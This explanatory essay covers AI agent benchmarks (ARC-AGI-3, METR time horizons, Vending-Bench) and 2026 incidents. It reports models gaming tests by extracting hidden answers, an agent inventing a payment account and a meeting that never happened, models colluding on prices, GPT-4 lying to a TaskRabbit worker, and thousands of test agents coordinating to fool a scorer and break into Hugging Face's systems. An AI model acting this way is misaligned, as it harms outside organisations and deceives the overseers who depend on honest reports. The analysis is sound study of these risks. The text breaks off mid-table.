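Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo and the ability to click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

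The first level of the public game ls20 looks like a small maze. It contains a movable square, a bar, a plus-shaped mark and a shape inside a box, all without labels. A player might work it out like this:

1. Pressing a direction key moves the square and shortens the bar. The square is probably the player's piece, and the bar a limited supply of moves.
2. Some blocks stop the square, so they are walls.
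3. When the square lands on the plus-shaped mark, a symbol on another part of the screen changes. A player who watches only the area around the square would miss this.
4. The symbol now matches the shape in the box. Perhaps the box is an exit that opens only when the two match.
5. The player moves the square into the box and the level ends, which confirms the guess.

In the 2025 preview version, each new level of a game introduced new mechanics, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A blog post by jyesawtellrickson, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, describes the full aim as matching the target's colour, shape and rotation and reaching it before the energy runs out.

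A program that pressed keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize required that random play beat any level except the introductory ones no more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six of the 13 people who tried the game ls20 completed all seven levels.

The games show less about purpose than ARC Prize suggests when it calls one of the tested abilities "goal-setting" and writes of the player's "intrinsic drive". Each model had to discover what counted as winning, but the prompt had told it that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The learning is also temporary, since the model's weights don't change.

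### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. An action counts only if it affects the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

To set the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one. If there are two in the middle, it takes the slower. With h as this baseline and a as the model's number of actions, the score for level l is:

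$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The cap stops a single clever shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.)

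Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what the earlier ones introduced. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented example in which a model completes four of a game's five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (capped) | 2.30 |
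| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.05/15, or about 34%. The model could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, without finishing the last level, however efficiently it played. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

### Results from March to September 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games that it does not publish. At launch, the best score was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then eased the scoring slightly, and its revised table put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. If each game had six levels, a model that matched people on the first level of every game and got no further would score 4.8%. The launch models were therefore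 failing most of the first levels or wasting many moves on them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto observed that AI would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Some of the early failure may have come from difficulty reading the screen. People see a coloured picture, while language models often receive thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20 in different forms. With raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image it needed 12 to 24, and when it could also write and run code it needed 6, against a human baseline of about 10. This was a single trial, but *DiG-bench*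 (2026) provides similar evidence. It includes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, on which the same model averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people.

ARC Prize had concluded that the format was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used software from Duke University, with the screens in the same format. But that software let the model run code on its record of the game, which could also have helped it read the grid. The launch scores probably understated how well models could infer rules, but they fairly measured how well the models coped with an unfamiliar format, which is part of general intelligence.

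More recent results come mostly from developers' own tests or from a separate competition for freely available models. Entrants get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Banwait reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first milestone prize. Banwait's entry included a program, written for these games, that describes the screen to the model, so the score depends on Banwait's engineering as well as the model's ability. Banwait also lists a self-reported score of about 99.9% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games.

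### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's 62.7% score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action and carries forward only whatever notes the model wrote. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the earlier parts when the record gets too long.

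The dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. No leading model had got past the first level of one public game with that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its records were condensed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's result of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. The first figure is nearly five times the second, but OpenAI claimed a tripling, so the two probably come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that testers may not use a harness that was built for the test or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

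ARC Prize had good reason to exclude specialised harnesses. With the Duke software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, a software project, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, but this self-reported score is weak evidence of how the model would do on games its developers have never seen.

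TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software for Astra's 99.9%. Its evidence comes from the results at different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run. The table below covers four of the six settings, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

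| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, so the harness clearly matters a great deal. But according to ARC Prize, the adapter only preserves and condenses the model's own earlier work. The model still has to find the rules, such as what a plus-shaped mark does.

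Under the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, which fits this explanation. With reasoning switched off, it may have written out its working in the visible reply, which the harness can keep.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two kinds of help, so Astra's near-perfect score must also depend on the model. But Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, so it is misleading to compare them, as many news reports did, including one by TNW.

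ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both the Standard and adapter scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

### How Astra compares with people

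Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when the AI succeeded.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for recording where things were and what to do next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate experiment, Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on screen.

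ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each one, not that every tester did. Most games had about ten testers, whom ARC Prize recruited from the general public in San Francisco. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only two of 14 succeeded.

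In a forum post, momom2 called the original comparison of 100% for people with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure to produce the contrast it wanted. The criticism has some merit, since the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. But that also makes it more impressive that Astra later beat the baseline.

Astra was also much more expensive than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learned from less experience of each game than people did, but that comparison counts only actions and leaves out cost.

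### Whether Astra had practised

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, holds that intelligence shows in what one does without preparation. ARC Prize similarly sees general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems a system was "not specifically designed or trained for". By this standard, it matters a great deal whether Astra had practised on similar games.

ARC Prize made its private games different from the public ones so that memorising the public games would not be enough. A developer could still generate thousands of new games in the same style and train a model on them. The Decoder raised this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, but there is no proof that Anthropic trained the model this way.

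Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, provides a partial check on whether training on similar games helped Claude Opus 5. The model improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if such training had helped. The same doubt applies to Astra, which also came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. A result on a very different set of new games would be more convincing than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

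ARC Prize has been cautious about Astra's result, although its website has said that we can declare AGI when an artificial system learns as efficiently as humans. Astra has now done that on these games, at least when efficiency is measured by the number of actions. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games, unlike the real world, are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end.

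## AI agents on long tasks and an AI-run shop

Ordinary work can last for days and rarely has fixed rules, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3. A programmer tracing a fault has to remember which repairs have already failed, and a shopkeeper has to reorder stock before it runs out. Agents doing such work must keep to an assigned goal over many steps, and doing so is a weak sign of purpose. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, tests this ability by giving agents tasks of known length. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has put agents in charge of small businesses, including a shop in Anthropic's office.

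### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

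1. METR pays people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or computer security. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check the ones that look like cheating.
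3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success for the shortest tasks and falls towards zero for the longest.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If t is the time a person needs for a task, T is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the predicted probability of success is:

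$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^b}$$

For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t/T is 1 and the probability is one half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for it, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows:

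| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The agent's success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so the 80% horizon is only about one-eleventh of the 50% horizon. If the agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The real gap is much wider, which suggests that some fairly short tasks are hard for the agent for reasons other than their length.

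METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate across a set of tasks does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each one.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

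### From minutes to at least 16 hours

METR's estimates have risen sharply in three years. The first four rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, which expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. This raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
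| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

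In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so its current figures differ somewhat from the January ones.

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the start date and the tasks used. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update gave the same figure for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon three to four times longer each year, while doubling every 89 days makes it about 17 times longer. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131.

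Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also much easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes in December 2024. The early part of the trend thus makes progress look greater than it was, but the growth since o1 is harder to dismiss.

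The latest figures are imprecise because they rest on too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When an agent completes most of the hardest tasks, METR cannot tell where its ability ends, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR called even its expanded task set "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026).

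Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a month later, she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) still does not take the 12-hour figure literally, which seems right. The recent models are clearly much better at these tasks than GPT-5 was, but nobody can say by how much.

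### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made METR's next measurement, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, even less certain. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

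METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks. The usual method probably underestimates what the model could do if it followed the rules, since it might have been able to complete honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. For someone deciding whether to trust the agent with work, though, 11.3 hours is the most sensible figure, because a faked result leaves the work undone.

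METR did not conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

In November 2026, METR released new measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

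This fits the pattern in mathematics, where models do best because software can check every proof. Developers have no similar way to check whether a research idea is worth a month's work.

### The objection to the 50% success bar

Soon after METR introduced the time horizon, Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that it "doesn't make much sense". They praised the tasks but objected to combining how long people take with how often a model succeeds. For example, the time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends mainly on the passage's length, and is much longer if the alphabet is unfamiliar. They thought one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one with tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and one with tasks that take 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then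 just reflect which tasks METR happened to pick.

A 50% bar is also easy to misunderstand. Marcus and Davis considered it absurd to say that OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 1.7 hours at the time, could do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours. They added that software may be a special case because AI developers had probably made extra training data for it.

METR agrees with some of this. It says a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do all two-hour intellectual tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It defends the 50% bar because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For example, extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is of little use for judging programming ability.

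METR's other answer is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher reliability should follow. Opus 4.5 fitted this pattern poorly at first, because its 50% horizon was a record but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The 80% horizon then rose to about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the improvement is not limited to lucky successes.

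Marcus and Davis were right that the horizon depends on the tasks. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that, on METR's tasks, the time people need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, which would be surprising if task length were as arbitrary as Marcus and Davis suggest. The horizon is useful for comparing successive models on the same tasks, but it is a poor guide to what one can safely hand over, because that depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone would notice it.

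Other evidence suggests that METR's tasks make agents look more capable than they are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other agents, and few involve a limited resource or penalize mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses companies' internal data to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. For example, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

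### The shop in Anthropic's office

Running a shop involves everything on Witkin's list. The shopkeeper deals with other people, money is limited, and a bad order is expensive. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a time horizon of about an hour, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment.

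The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its goal came from the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness gives the model. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the main instruction: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The prompt also told Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and warned it not to order far more than the shop could hold.

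Claudius could search the web, send email, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had a note-taking tool, because a month of messages would not fit in the model's context. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

The business lost money. Anthropic's employees soon found they could talk Claudius into bad deals, and it sold them tungsten cubes, small and very heavy blocks of metal, at a substantial loss. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account on the payment service Venmo. It told customers to send their payments there.

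Around 1 April, Claudius began writing as though it were a person. It told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff said that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

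Anthropic called the episode an "identity crisis", the kind of name Mitchell warned about. A person having such a crisis loses a settled sense of who they are. Claude learned from text written by people, in which someone who promises a delivery normally has a body. Once its context contained a few messages written as if it had a body, it was likely to produce more. Nobody knows exactly what set the episode off, but it is better evidence of how easily an agent loses track of its situation than of any inner life.

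Andon Labs ran other shops with similar results. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents used their tools well and managed small tasks, but they were poor at long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent offered customers credit at its happy-hour price, which Andon Labs compared to a loan on terrible terms.

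Later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried again with newer Claude models. They gave Claudius better software for tracking customers, stock and costs, and required it to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. They also added an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive and another to sell custom merchandise. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in this second phase, though Seymour Cash contributed little, since it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

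The shop improved partly because the model did and partly because people rebuilt the harness to compensate for the model's weaknesses. The improvement is still real, since ordinary businesses use checklists for the same reason, but Project Vend can't show how much of it came from the model. An agent with more general ability would have noticed that it kept losing money on tungsten cubes and made its own checklist.

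### A simulated year of vending

In a real shop, each agent gets only one run, and the customers may be colleagues who enjoy tricking it. Andon Labs therefore also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which every model runs a similar business. In the first version, published in 2025, the better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. For instance, an agent would misread a delivery date, try to sell goods that had not arrived, and then send increasingly strange messages instead of waiting.

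The second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the agent orders goods, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500 and that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The harness removes old messages when the context gets too long, so the agent must rely on notes and reminders.

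Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, but no person has played the whole year to test this calculation. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported results from a variant in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition lowers what each machine can earn, so that score can't be fairly compared with the $63,000 estimate. Still, Opus 5 ended with over 20 times the starting balance of the standard version, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had struggled to run a shop from a refrigerator.

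The three models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Nobody had told the models to fix prices, so this is a stronger sign of purpose than restocking a machine. Price fixing is also an obvious way to make money, which was their assigned goal.

### Whose goal the agent pursues

Staying on task over thousands of messages is a real achievement. An agent that runs a simulated shop for a year has to connect an order placed in March with a delivery in April and a price in May. METR's early work found that lacking a particular skill caused fewer failures than being unable to string many actions together, a weakness that has clearly shrunk since.

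This persistence, however, depends on text that the harness keeps supplying, because the model's weights stay frozen. If the harness dropped the instruction to make a profit, and no note repeated it, the model would retain nothing about this particular shop. If the instruction were changed to giving the stock away, the same model would most likely do that instead. People also need reminders, but someone who wants to get rich still wants to after losing their notebook.

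Notes can also preserve mistakes. Once the invented security meeting was in the record, Claudius treated it as fact, and this mistake happened to be helpful. A false note about a payment or a delivery could have misled the agent for weeks. But better memory would not solve every problem. In the first version of Vending-Bench, breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context filled up. Agents made mistakes even while their instructions and recent history were still in the context.

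The cases where agents departed from their instructions are the best candidates for goals of their own, but training explains these cases more simply. Claudius was supposed to make a profit but kept giving discounts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to solve METR's tasks but looked for the answers instead. No prompt asked for either behavior, and both recurred across many situations. Developers train chatbots to be helpful to the person they are talking to, which works against making a profit when customers ask for free tungsten. They also train models on tasks with automatic scoring, where an undetected shortcut earns the same reward as a proper solution.

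An origin in training should not disqualify these tendencies as goals, since people's goals come from upbringing and evolution. But we lack evidence that the agents organise their behaviour around these tendencies over time. Claudius, for example, did not plan ways to give more discounts or protect its ability to give them.

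## AI agents that acted without permission in 2026

Claudius's discounts cost a little money and did no other harm. Many well-informed people have believed that today's chatbots are far from dangerous autonomy, meaning the ability to do serious harm that nobody asked for and to keep going when people try to stop them.

LeCun, the best known of them, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that a house cat was smarter than the best language models. He said they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to reason and plan. He also argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence.

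By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that even if AI becomes very capable, its power will depend on what people allow it to do. They say ordinary engineering can limit that power by restricting a system's access, monitoring it for problems and keeping a way to shut it down. They also expect early failures to protect people from worse ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

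Several incidents in 2026 tested two predictions about AI agents. LeCun's view suggests that agents will be unable to carry out a long, coordinated plan, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that developers will catch bad behaviour while it is still minor.

### Whether a model could copy itself and survive

A developer can switch off an agent that runs on the developer's own computers. The most worrying kind of autonomy would therefore be a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and pay for its own upkeep.

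Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, to test whether an early version could make money, set up more copies of itself and avoid shutdown. The testers ran the model in a simple loop that let it execute code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at all three tasks. In one exercise, after help from researchers, the model told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots.

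The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the component skills separately, including obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, installing a copy on another machine and keeping it running. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 said that success rates had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed and had not seen any model make one spontaneously.

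That caution is reasonable because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would need every step to work. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

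In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. On 8 July, one agent posted a request for ideas to what became the main message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few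 days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

On 11 July, the search led the agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents had previously exchanged dramatic messages on the social network Moltbook, but this time the messages led to a break-in that Hugging Face could confirm.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A later lawsuit alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla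 kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with help from its own AI-based monitoring. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff received their first alert, about activity in OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. They connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

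Nobody at OpenAI had deliberately ended the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's research systems until the company began stopping the tests on 19 July.

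The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, which required only the correct flag. They had good reason to expect the check, because the published version includes it. Any agent that had the flag could have submitted it days earlier and passed.

### What the agents were after

The investigators' main evidence on motives is the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They labelled every motive expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding a solution or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions were for about 30%.

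These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labelling carefully. There was too much text for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol labelled it. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the conduct look better than it was.

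OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for solutions more than the scorer. The difference matters little for the question of purpose, since both were ways of passing the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their assignment, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A few agents refused. One other agent hesitated to do unauthorised harm, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

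Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent could learn about the scorer by ending its run early and then send back whatever it discovered. Agents recruited volunteers to do this and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a large budget left reasoned that stopping would forfeit its chance, but agreed after deciding that its chance was probably already close to zero.

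### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

AISI found a similar problem in its own testing, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the limits of what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people or organisations.

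| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
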